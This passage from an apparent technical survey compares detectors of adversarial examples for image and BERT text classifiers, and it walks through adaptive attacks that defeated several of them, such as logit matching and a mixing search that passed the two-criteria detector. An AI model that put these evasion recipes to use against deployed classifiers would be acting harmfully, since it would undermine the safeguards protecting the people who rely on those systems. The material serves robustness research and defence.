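with equality when the gradient points along the direction of sharpest curvature. Take $\lVert g \rVert = 1$ and $c = 1$. With almost no curvature the bound is 1. At $\nu = 4$ it is 0.5, and at $\nu = 12$ it is 0.33. Even a perfectly flat loss gives a finite distance, $c / \lVert g \rVert$, and curvature shortens it.

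Experiments agree with the formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images generated by DeepFool. The curvature of the loss around test images dropped sharply, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255 rose from 0.2 to 56.9 percent. To test whether lower curvature caused the robustness, they then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial images. Their method, CURE, adds the term $\lVert \nabla \ell(x + hv) - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2$ to the training loss, with $v$ along the sign of the gradient, where curvature tends to be high. After 20 passes through the training data, CURE raised a network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from zero to 36.3 percent. Adversarial training reached 43.7 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9 to 81.2 percent with CURE, and was 79.4 percent with adversarial training.

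So lower curvature accounts for much, but not all, of what adversarial training achieves. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was also flatter after adversarial training in both architectures they tried. The training method made far more difference to the boundary's shape than the architecture did.

Reducing the curvature of a network's activation functions doesn't always make it more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation function's maximum second derivative and trained a network adversarially at each setting. Robust accuracy peaked when this value was between 4 and 10 and fell on either side. They explain the peak by the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, which was smallest in the same range. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the findings about input curvature,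 which concern the Hessian with respect to the input.

Robust training lowers the loss curvature around clean images, so a threshold set on the original network no longer gives the same false positive rate on the robustly trained one. A detector that rejects high curvature may reject almost nothing. Recomputing the threshold on clean images restores the false positive rate, but the detector still can't separate adversarial inputs from clean ones if their curvature no longer differs.

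In the logistic model, an input on the boundary has 2,500 times the curvature of one classified with 99.99 percent confidence, but only 2.8 times the curvature of one classified with 90 percent confidence. This suggests that if robust training lowers the network's confidence on clean images, adversarial inputs near the boundary will stand out far less. The published figures for HEAD and the boundary detector come from ordinarily trained networks, so an operator who uses adversarial training would have to measure both again.

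## Scoring an input by how it responds to small changes

A detector can move the input a short distance and record how the network's output changes, instead of computing second derivatives, which miss any nearby edge between linear pieces. Some detectors look for the most damaging change of a given size. Others add random noise, or run a complete attack on the input and count the steps it takes. Most of these detectors assume that adversarial inputs are more fragile than clean ones, and attackers have defeated several by building adversarial inputs that are no more fragile.

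### The largest rise in loss nearby

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, score an input by its sharpness, the largest rise in loss that any change of limited size can produce. For an input $x_0$ with predicted class $\hat y$ and a radius $\epsilon$, this is

$$S(x_0) = \max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell(x, \hat y) - \ell(x_0, \hat y)$$

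The detector applies the score to text classifiers. It looks for the maximum by running projected gradient descent (PGD) on the input for up to ten steps. Words can't change by small amounts, so PGD changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network.

The radius has a large effect on the score. In the logistic classifier with $\lVert w \rVert = 10$, the largest rise comes from moving straight towards the boundary:

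| Probability of the predicted class | Largest rise, radius 0.3 | Largest rise, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 9.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.40 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 1.16 |

At a radius of 0.3, an input on the boundary scores more than 1,200 times as high as the most confident input. At a radius of 1, the boundary input scores only 8 times as high, because the most confident input is 0.92 from the boundary and the search can cross that distance. A wider search therefore makes confident errors look less flat, provided that it finds the maximum.

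With a fixed number of steps, PGD gets closer to the maximum for some inputs than for others, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues measure how far the search still has to go with the Frank-Wolfe gap. This is the largest further rise inside the ball that a linear approximation at the current point $x_k$ predicts:

$$g(x_k) = \max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \leq \epsilon} (x - x_k) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_k) = \epsilon \lVert \nabla \ell(x_k) \rVert - (x_k - x_0) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_k)$$

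The step size then shrinks in proportion to the gap, and the search stops when the gap reaches a chosen value $g_{\min}$:

$$\eta_k = \eta_0 \cdot \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(x_k) - g_{\min}}{g(x_0) - g_{\min}}\right)$$

If the gap starts at 2 and $g_{\min}$ is 0.5, the step is half its original size when the gap has fallen to 1.25. The paper prints "min" instead of "max" in this formula, which would make every step zero. It also prints $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the expression for the gap, where a ball of radius $\epsilon$ requires $\epsilon$.

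Bringing every input to the same gap raised the AUC against BERT-Attack, a word-replacement attack, from 0.811 to 0.954 on one dataset and from 0.924 to 0.987 on another. But it may also reintroduce the problem with confident errors. In the logistic model, the gradient at 99.99 percent confidence has length 0.001, so with a radius of 1 the gap starts at 0.001. If $g_{\min}$ is larger than that, the search stops before its first step and the input scores zero, even though the loss rises by 1.16 within the ball.

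Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on BERT, a language model that they had trained further to classify text. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, which are positive or negative, and AGNews contains news articles on four topics. Each attack replaces words with similar ones until the label changes. The AUCs were:

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.984 |
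| TextFooler | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.988 |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 0.751 | 0.907 | 0.728 |

The adjusted TextFooler has stricter rules about which replacements preserve meaning and grammar. On AGNews, this cuts the sharpness detector's AUC from 0.988 to 0.728. The drop probably comes from the sentences rather than the sharpness calculation, since most detectors that don't compute sharpness also got worse. On the same articles, the AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.670 for a detector that estimates how common a text's features are. Replacements that fit better make the altered text more like ordinary text, both to a reader and in the network's features. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure which property of the sentences made the difference.

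They also report accuracy, such as 96.3 percent for TextFooler on AGNews, but at the best possible threshold, which an operator can't know in advance. More usefully, they give the share of clean texts that the detector accepts when it catches 95 percent of attacks. For TextFooler, this implies false positive rates of 4 percent on AGNews, 14 percent on IMDB and 30 percent on SST-2. They leave the adjusted TextFooler out of that comparison.

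All four attacks were oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector. Zheng and colleagues attribute the sharpness of adversarial texts to training, which lowers the loss around ordinary texts, and to attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just across the decision boundary. If an attacker kept replacing words until the classifier was confident in the new label, the text should get a much lower score, but they did not test this.

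### Random noise and the gap between logits

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), uses random noise instead of the most damaging change. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $i$ any other class. The test adds many random perturbations $\delta$ to the input and measures how much class $i$ gains on class $y$ on average:

$$\bar\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big) - \big(z_i(x) - z_y(x)\big)\Big]$$

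The test rejects the input if the gain is above a threshold for any class $i$. In a linear network, noise that averages to zero produces zero gain for every input, so the test responds only to nonlinearity in the logits. For a smooth network and small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel, the gain is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of the second-derivative matrix of $z_i - z_y$. The same matrix, with the opposite sign, appears in the formula for boundary curvature.

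Tramèr and colleagues took the statistic apart to see what an attacker would need to do. The second bracket doesn't depend on the noise, so the average splits into two terms:

$$\bar\Delta_i = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_1$ measures sensitivity to noise and is large when noise often changes the label. The term $s_2$ measures confidence, as the lead of the predicted class before any noise. Their sum is the part of the lead that noise removes. Some invented numbers show why the test works against standard attacks:

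| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| PGD trained to withstand noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |

A threshold of 3 separates the photograph from all three attacks. The last row shows an adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues tried themselves. It averages PGD's gradient over many noisy copies of the image (expectation over transformation). This makes the label more stable under noise, but PGD's objective still rewards confidence, so the lead stays abnormally large and the test catches most of these images.

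An attacker needs an error with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying the logits of a clean image. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

When the match is good, the network gives $x'$ the same label as $x_t$ and the same lead over every other class, so $s_2$ is ordinary. This objective, known as logit matching, doesn't directly target $s_1$, but most of the resulting images withstood noise well enough to pass.

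Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4 percent on CIFAR-10 for $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Logit matching cut this to 17 percent. A stronger version of the test, with ten sources of noise, caught only 10 percent of the adversarial images. Each extra source gives a clean image another chance to be flagged, so the operator has to loosen all the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed. In their final attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the logit-matching objective over noisy copies, which dealt with $s_1$ as well. The detection rate fell to 0 percent, below the false positive rate, and the network misclassified every image. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

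Logit matching may not work on adversarially trained networks, where earlier research found it hard to copy another class's logits. Tramèr and colleagues expect that their attack would probably fail on these networks, and leave open whether a different attack would succeed.

### Noise and distance to the boundary together

The noise test accepts an input that sits far enough inside the wrong class, provided that its confidence isn't extreme. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to close this gap with a second criterion that rejects inputs too far from a boundary. Their detector computes two kinds of score. With $h(x)$ as the network's probabilities, the first is the change that Gaussian noise causes:

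$$\Delta = \lVert h(x) - h(x + \delta) \rVert_1, \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The second is $K$, the number of gradient steps an attack needs to change the input's label. The detector counts the steps to a chosen class and to any other class, and rejects the input if $\Delta$ or either count is too large.

Natural images satisfy both criteria because random noise and a gradient attack move the image in very different directions. For example, if a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels lies 0.3 from a flat boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about 39, or 130 times the distance to the boundary. But the noise's component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it changes the label about once in 740 tries. A gradient attack moves the image straight towards the boundary, so it needs to move it only 0.3.

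The criteria seemed to conflict for an attacker, because an adversarial image has to move away from the boundary to withstand noise but stay close to it to keep $K$ small. Yu and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet photographs with an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms, one to mislead the network and three to pass the checks. The results seemed to show a trade-off. With PGD's loss and a small learning rate, the noise criterion alone caught 58.5 percent of the images and the targeted step count caught 20.5 percent. With a learning rate ten times as large, the figures were 6.6 and 72.4 percent. Across all the attack variants, the whole detector caught at least 49 percent of the images at a false positive rate of 20 percent, and at least 26 percent at a rate of 10 percent. A similar detector without the step count caught almost nothing.

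Even if these figures are accurate, rejecting a fifth of all clean images to catch half the attacks is a poor tradeoff. However, the attacks had a large $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, which often distorts the image visibly. With a limit of 0.03 and an attacker unaware of the detector, the detector caught about 98 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Yu and colleagues advised against using it on CIFAR-10, where clean images tolerate less noise and lie further from the decision boundary relative to their size.

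The trade-off came from the attack. The noise criterion sets a minimum distance from the boundary and the step count sets a maximum, but clean images pass both, so some distances must satisfy both. In the flat example, an adversarial image 0.3 beyond the boundary would withstand noise exactly as well as the clean image 0.3 in front of it, and an attack would have to move it the same distance to change its label.

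Tramèr and colleagues found such images by a simple search:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a confident adversarial image $x'$.
2. Mix it with the original image, $x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)x$, and run the detector on the mixture.
3. If the mixture withstands noise but takes too many steps to attack, it is too deep in the wrong class, so lower $\alpha$.
4. If it is easy to attack but fails the noise criterion, it is too close to the boundary, so raise $\alpha$.
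5. Stop when it passes both. If it fails both, start again from a new $x'$.

(The paper's text has the updates in steps 3 and 4 the wrong way round.) The network's accuracy fell to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The attack kept its changes within the size limits Yu and colleagues had set.

Tramèr and colleagues also explain why the original attack did so much worse. Balancing even two loss terms is often difficult, and this attack had four, with extra weight on misleading the network. The code also left out the sign function that PGD normally applies to the gradient under an $L_\infty$ limit. Without it, the length of each step depends on the length of the gradient, which can be as large as 1 for an uncertain prediction and smaller than 0.00001 for a confident one. The detector used the same code to count steps, so an image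 that the network classified confidently could take many steps to attack even if the boundary was near. This made the count a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign function, but they didn't test this.

### A noise test for radiology

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a noise test to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Each network gives a single probability that the image shows disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise eight times, takes the median change in that probability, and rejects the image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images. If the changes for clean images followed a bell curve, this test would reject about 5 percent of those images.

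Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried noise levels from 0.01 to 0.05 and reported results for the level that worked best with each network and kind of image. On average, the detector caught 94.8 percent of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 3.0 percent. The average covers three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, PGD and DeepFool. Detection rates ranged from 81.7 to 99.8 percent. Unlike most studies in this area, this one gives both rates at a threshold that an operator could compute beforehand. But they chose the noise level using the detection results, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic for new attacks.

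The test conditions favoured the detector, however. Every attack was oblivious and stopped as soon as the label changed, so even PGD left its images close to the boundary, where noise easily undoes an attack. The main results also exclude failed attacks and images that the network already misclassified. When one of the X-ray networks was tested on all 624 test images, including those whose attacks had failed, the detection rate was 86.1 percent, though some of the undetected attacks would have done no harm.

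Yu and colleagues made an attack resistant to noise by adding the expected change under noise to the attack's loss. Within about 100 steps, the images' sensitivity to noise had fallen into the range of clean images. They introduced their step count for this reason. Seven years later, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concluded that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their radiology detector, because it is difficult to make an attack resistant to noise. They did not try to make one, and their detector has no equivalent of the step count.

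### The cost of an attack as a score

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes A2D, which attacks each input, counts the iterations until the label changes, and rejects the input if there are too few. The two-criteria detector instead treats an input as suspicious if it is hard to attack. Both tests can work because they respond to different attacks. A2D responds to images from DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, which change label again almost immediately, while the two-criteria detector responds to images deep inside the wrong class, which take longer to change label than clean ones.

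Zhao and colleagues first checked their assumption with CLEVER, an estimate of the smallest change that would alter an input's label. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.385, against 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.274 for those from the fast gradient sign method. CLEVER can take 1,150 seconds per image, which is why the detector counts attack steps instead. If clean inputs need $\mu$ steps on average with standard deviation $\sigma$, an input that needs $a$ steps gets the score

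$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The detector rejects the input if $z$ is below −1.28, which gives a 10 percent false positive rate when the step counts are normally distributed. If they aren't, the detector transforms the counts first. Fitting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ requires only clean inputs. Zhao and colleagues also built a version that compares the input's step count with the counts for known clean and adversarial inputs, and another that combines several attacks.

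When the detector used the basic iterative method as its attack, its AUC on ImageNet was between 0.973 and 0.981 for all four attacks tested. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.990 for DeepFool but 0.899 for the fast gradient sign method, and 0.712 for that method on a second, less accurate network, whose clean images were easy to attack. The AUCs don't show how high some false positive rates were. The CIFAR-10 detector caught 93.0 percent of attacks with a threshold that rejected up to 26 percent of clean images. The ImageNet detector caught 95.2 percent of attacks and rejected 10.4 percent of clean images.

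Zhao and colleagues considered two adaptive attacks. The direct one would add the step count to the attack's loss. They called this infeasible and didn't try it, because a step count has no gradient and every iteration would require running another attack. But the search that defeated the two-criteria detector didn't need a gradient, because it ran the detector on a series of mixtures and compared the results with the thresholds. The same search could in principle find an image that takes an ordinary number of steps to attack.

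The second adaptive attack raises $\kappa$, the confidence margin in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 increased the number of steps needed to attack the resulting image from 1.4 to 34, while the $L_2$ size of the perturbation grew only from 0.41 to 0.99. In a separate test, the detector's threshold for CIFAR-10 was 35 steps, so a slightly larger $\kappa$ might have evaded it.

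Zhao and colleagues mostly tested this attack against A2D combined with other defences. On handwritten digits, A2D alone caught every adversarial image up to $\kappa = 15$ and about 97 percent at $\kappa = 20$. A second detector, designed for large changes, caught the rest. On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network and limited the $L_2$ change to 1.6, and at most 3 percent of attacks succeeded. These results are good evidence that the combination works against attackers who only raise confidence. They don't report how A2D alone performs on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where raising confidence is much easier.

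### Gradient directions and gradient similarity

Instead of counting steps, a detector can look at the direction of the first one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, take a small signed-gradient step from the input and record how the network's features move. For a class $k$ and step size $\epsilon_0$, this movement is

$$d_k(x) = f\big(x + \epsilon_0\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, k))\big) - f(x)$$

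where $f$ gives the features of a late layer. They compute the same movement for two other images. One is a copy of the input with random changes to at most three pixels, and the other is the most similar clean image of the predicted class from a reference collection. For clean inputs, the three movements tend to point the same way. For adversarial inputs they tend to diverge. The detector measures the angles between each pair for the four most probable classes, in two layers, and passes the results to a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that has learned from examples of attacks.

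Against five oblivious attacks, the average AUC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. These scores are partly due to training on the same attack used in testing. When the forest was trained only on the fast gradient sign method, its AUC for Carlini-Wagner images on one ImageNet network was 0.837, compared with 0.910 when its training included Carlini-Wagner images.

Wu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the method and used PGD to mislead the network and align all the movements at once. The AUC was between 0.625 and 0.641, not far above guessing. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the attack misled the network only 53.5 to 60.3 percent of the time. It added every check to a single loss, as Yu and colleagues had done when attacking their own detector. A better attack would probably mislead the network more often and lower the AUC further.

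Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, change the weights in thought rather than the input. They ask whether the small weight change that would best fit the input's predicted label resembles the changes that would fit the training examples. For an input $x'$ and a training example $x^*$, the comparison is

$$GS(x^*, x') = \nabla_\theta L(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x^*)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The idea comes from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one input would change if training gave more weight to a particular example. Influence functions also require the inverse of the weight-space Hessian. On 1,000 digits, multiplying by an approximate inverse did little more than rescale the gradients, so Dhaliwal and Shintre left it out.

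They split the score into the length of the input's gradient and the cosine of its angle with each training gradient. The length separates adversarial inputs well only near the decision boundary. On two CIFAR-10 classes, all of DeepFool's images had longer gradients than their originals, but only 2 percent did when an iterative attack continued after the label changed, which is the saturation problem again. The cosine was more reliable, and a detector based on it had AUCs between 0.99 and 1.00 against oblivious attacks on digits, the two CIFAR-10 classes and Android malware.

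An attacker with full knowledge had to get past a simpler detector, with one threshold for the length and another for the largest cosine. On digits, the AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.96. On the two CIFAR-10 classes it was between 0.50 and 0.59, so the score was now little better than chance on colour photographs. The abstract reports only the result on digits.

### Computing cost

These detectors range from a handful of extra predictions to a full attack on every input. Published timings come from different machines, so the amount of work is easier to compare:

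| Detector | Work for one input |
|---|---|
| Radiology noise test | 9 predictions |
| Gradient similarity | 1 weight gradient, compared with stored gradients of training examples |
| Sharpness | Up to 10 input gradients |
| Gradient directions | 12 input gradients, 4 of which can be stored, and a search for a similar image |
| A2D, basic iterative method | On average 4 queries for a clean ImageNet image, 65 for a clean CIFAR-10 image |
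| Noise test with ten sources | Thousands of predictions |
| Noise and step counts | About 5 seconds for a clean ImageNet image |

A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three predictions, so the sharpness score takes about as much as 30 predictions. Gradient similarity also requires storing gradients, each with as many entries as the network has weights.

Detectors that run an attack can take longer on clean inputs than on adversarial ones. Yu and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds for the noise check on a clean ImageNet image, 0.4 seconds for the targeted step count and 4.5 seconds for the untargeted one. The untargeted count takes so long because a low limit on the number of steps would reject too many clean images. A2D can stop much earlier because it will accept any input that survives more steps than the threshold. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the number of steps in this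 way.

A slow detector slows down an attacker who has to run it repeatedly. When Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the two-criteria detector, they checked 1,000 mixtures per image, which took several minutes and sometimes missed the narrow range that would pass. A binary search finds the mixing weight $\alpha$ to within 0.0001 in 14 checks.

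## Scoring an input by its internal features

A detector can also compare an input's features with those of clean training images, without changing the input. Most of these detectors need only one ordinary prediction and some stored data, so they run much faster than a detector that attacks every input. They rely on the assumption that an adversarial input is assigned to the wrong class but lacks that class's usual features, and they differ mainly in how they measure this mismatch.

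### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues' density score, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, uses only the last hidden layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features there, $t$ the predicted class and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training image gets a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image's features are close to the input's. The detector, which needs only clean images, rejects the input if the average score is below a threshold.

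The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs everything together. The right value varies a lot. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned the bandwidth for the same kind of score to 3.79 for handwritten digits and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. In the formula above, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.93 with the larger bandwidth and less than a millionth with the smaller one.

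Because density can miss inputs very close to the wrong class's training images, Feinman and colleagues added a second score. They ran the network 50 times, each time switching off a random selection of its units (dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression trained on examples of attacks then combined the two scores, so the detector no longer relied on clean data alone. Its AUC over all the attacks was 0.926 on digits, 0.902 on house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

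The evidence on CIFAR-10 conflicts. Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and found that 92.4 percent of the adversarial images had a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner used the $L_2$ version and found that 80 percent had a higher density. Both measurements may be right, because the networks differed and the mean $L_2$ change was 2.70 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, since the fast gradient sign method made equally large changes in the first experiment and lowered the density only 70.1 percent of the time. A detector has to catch small changes as well as large ones, and a threshold on low density can't do that if small changes usually raise the density.

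On digits, the density score did catch the oblivious attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to their usual attack:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \Big(\ell(x') + \max\big(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the term that rewards misclassification, and $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. The new attack started from the result of the ordinary one, so each stage could use a different $c$. It evaded the detector, but the mean $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which may be large enough for a person to begin to notice.

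The attacker doesn't need the defender's data either. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from only 100 random training images. They then gave the defender 95 percent of the training data and the attacker the other 5 percent, and the attack worked just as well with the same amount of change to the images.

The dropout score was more robust. It caught 95 percent of oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, meaning those made without knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attack still succeeded 98 percent of the time, but it needed a mean change of 1.1. That change is several times larger than usual, though still invisible.

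### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats a step of a given length the same in every direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead compare each step with how much clean features vary in that direction. From $N$ training images with features $f(x_i)$ and labels $y_i$, they compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

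$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (f(x_i) - \mu_c)(f(x_i) - \mu_c)^T$$

An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose there are two features and one class, with its mean at the origin. The features are uncorrelated, and their variances are 4 and 0.01, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ has 0.25 and 100 on its diagonal.

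| Features | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 |

The short step scores 11 times as high as the long one. It covers five standard deviations in a direction where clean features hardly vary, while the long step covers only one and a half.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by linking it to the softmax function. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the term $f(x)^T \Sigma^{-1} f(x)$ is the same for every class and cancels from the class probabilities. This leaves a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. They infer that the features of a trained softmax network might follow such Gaussians. This isn't proof, since other feature distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. But assigning each image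 to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network.

The full detector uses several layers. It takes the features at the end of each block of the network, averages each channel over all positions in the image, and fits separate means and a separate covariance for each layer. Before scoring, it also moves the input slightly in the direction that reduces the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D^2(x)\big)$$

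This step requires a gradient for each layer, but it helps to separate clean inputs from abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues measured its effect by testing a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers. Scoring with the last layer alone gave an AUC of 0.939. Adding the step raised this to 0.983, and using all the layers as well raised it to 0.991.

A logistic regression combines the layers' distances into a weighted sum. The means and covariances come from clean data, but the weights and the step size $\epsilon$ are tuned on examples of known attacks. In their experiments on adversarial images, Lee and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the test images for this tuning.

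Their introduction reports a 95.8 percent detection rate for Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent false positive rate. This figure is probably mislabelled, because the results section gives 95.8 percent as the AUC for the same network and attack. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.958 would correspond to a detection rate of about 79 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate, and about 55 percent at 1 percent.

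### Why Mahalanobis distance works

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) investigate why the score works even though its assumption that all classes share a covariance is implausible. The last layer of a classifier compares features by their angle, so each class's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction.

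They split the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer into principal components, ordered from the most variation to the least. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$, and $y_i$ the input's displacement from the mean along it. The squared distance is then a sum with one term per component,

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

so they could compute it from some components and leave out the rest. They also trained a simple classifier on each group of components. The AUC is for detecting house numbers.

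| Components | Classification accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |

Detection depends entirely on the 503 components that carry almost no information about the class, and including the nine that determine the class doesn't improve it. This is probably because an ordinary attack is designed only to change the label, so its loss doesn't keep the other components within their usual narrow range. Dividing by a tiny variance then magnifies any departure from that range. The 32 pixel features in HEAD, the curvature detector, use the same effect in the image itself.

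Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was close to that of the original class-based score, at 0.958 against 0.959 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.910 against 0.914 for DeepFool images. They conclude that the score doesn't depend on the network's confidence in a class. On CIFAR-100, however, removing the class means lowered the AUC for DeepFool from 0.853 to 0.735 on the same type of network, so the classes matter in some cases.

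A signal in low-variance directions can also come from a quirk of the data. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that looked for unusual principal components in the pixels themselves. It worked on handwritten digits because the border pixels in that dataset are almost always black, and attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images. They could also evade the detector on digits by leaving the low-variance components unchanged.

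The same approach may work against Mahalanobis distance. The low-variance components of the last hidden layer have little influence on the label, so an attacker who adds $D^2$ to the loss may be able to keep their values typical and still cause a misclassification. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kamoi and Kobayashi report trying this; all their attacks were oblivious.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

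Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions an input's neighbours seem to fill. When the radius of a disc doubles, its area grows by a factor of $2^2$, and the volume of a ball grows by $2^3$, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. LID applies this idea to data by counting how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the nearest $k$ neighbours as

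$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\big(r_k(x) / r_i(x)\big)}$$

If an input's five nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, dividing 5 by each distance and taking natural logarithms gives 1.61, 0.92, 0.51, 0.22 and 0. These add up to 3.26, so the estimated dimension is 5/3.26, or 1.53. If the distances are instead 4, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 5, the sum is 0.498 and the estimate is 10.0. The second estimate is higher because most of the volume of a ball in a space with many dimensions lies near its surface, so neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

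Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves both estimates unchanged, so LID does not measure density, which falls as the neighbours get further away.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Clean images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it will probably move the image off that surface, and the nearest clean images are then likely to lie in many different directions.

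The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector computes an LID estimate from every layer, including pooling and softmax layers. It compares the input with a random batch of 100 clean images and uses the nearest 20, or the nearest 30 for images of house numbers. A logistic regression combines the estimates. It is trained to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones, so building the detector requires examples of known attacks.

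On CIFAR-10, LID's AUC was 0.989 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.824 for the fast gradient sign method. Lee and colleagues tested LID on two other CIFAR-10 networks and got nearly the reverse, 0.80 to 0.82 for Carlini-Wagner and at least 0.98 for the fast gradient sign method. Detection performance evidently depends as much on the network and attack settings as on the score used.

Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their detector by adding an LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack failed every time against the full detector and at least 95.7 percent of the time against a version that used a single layer.

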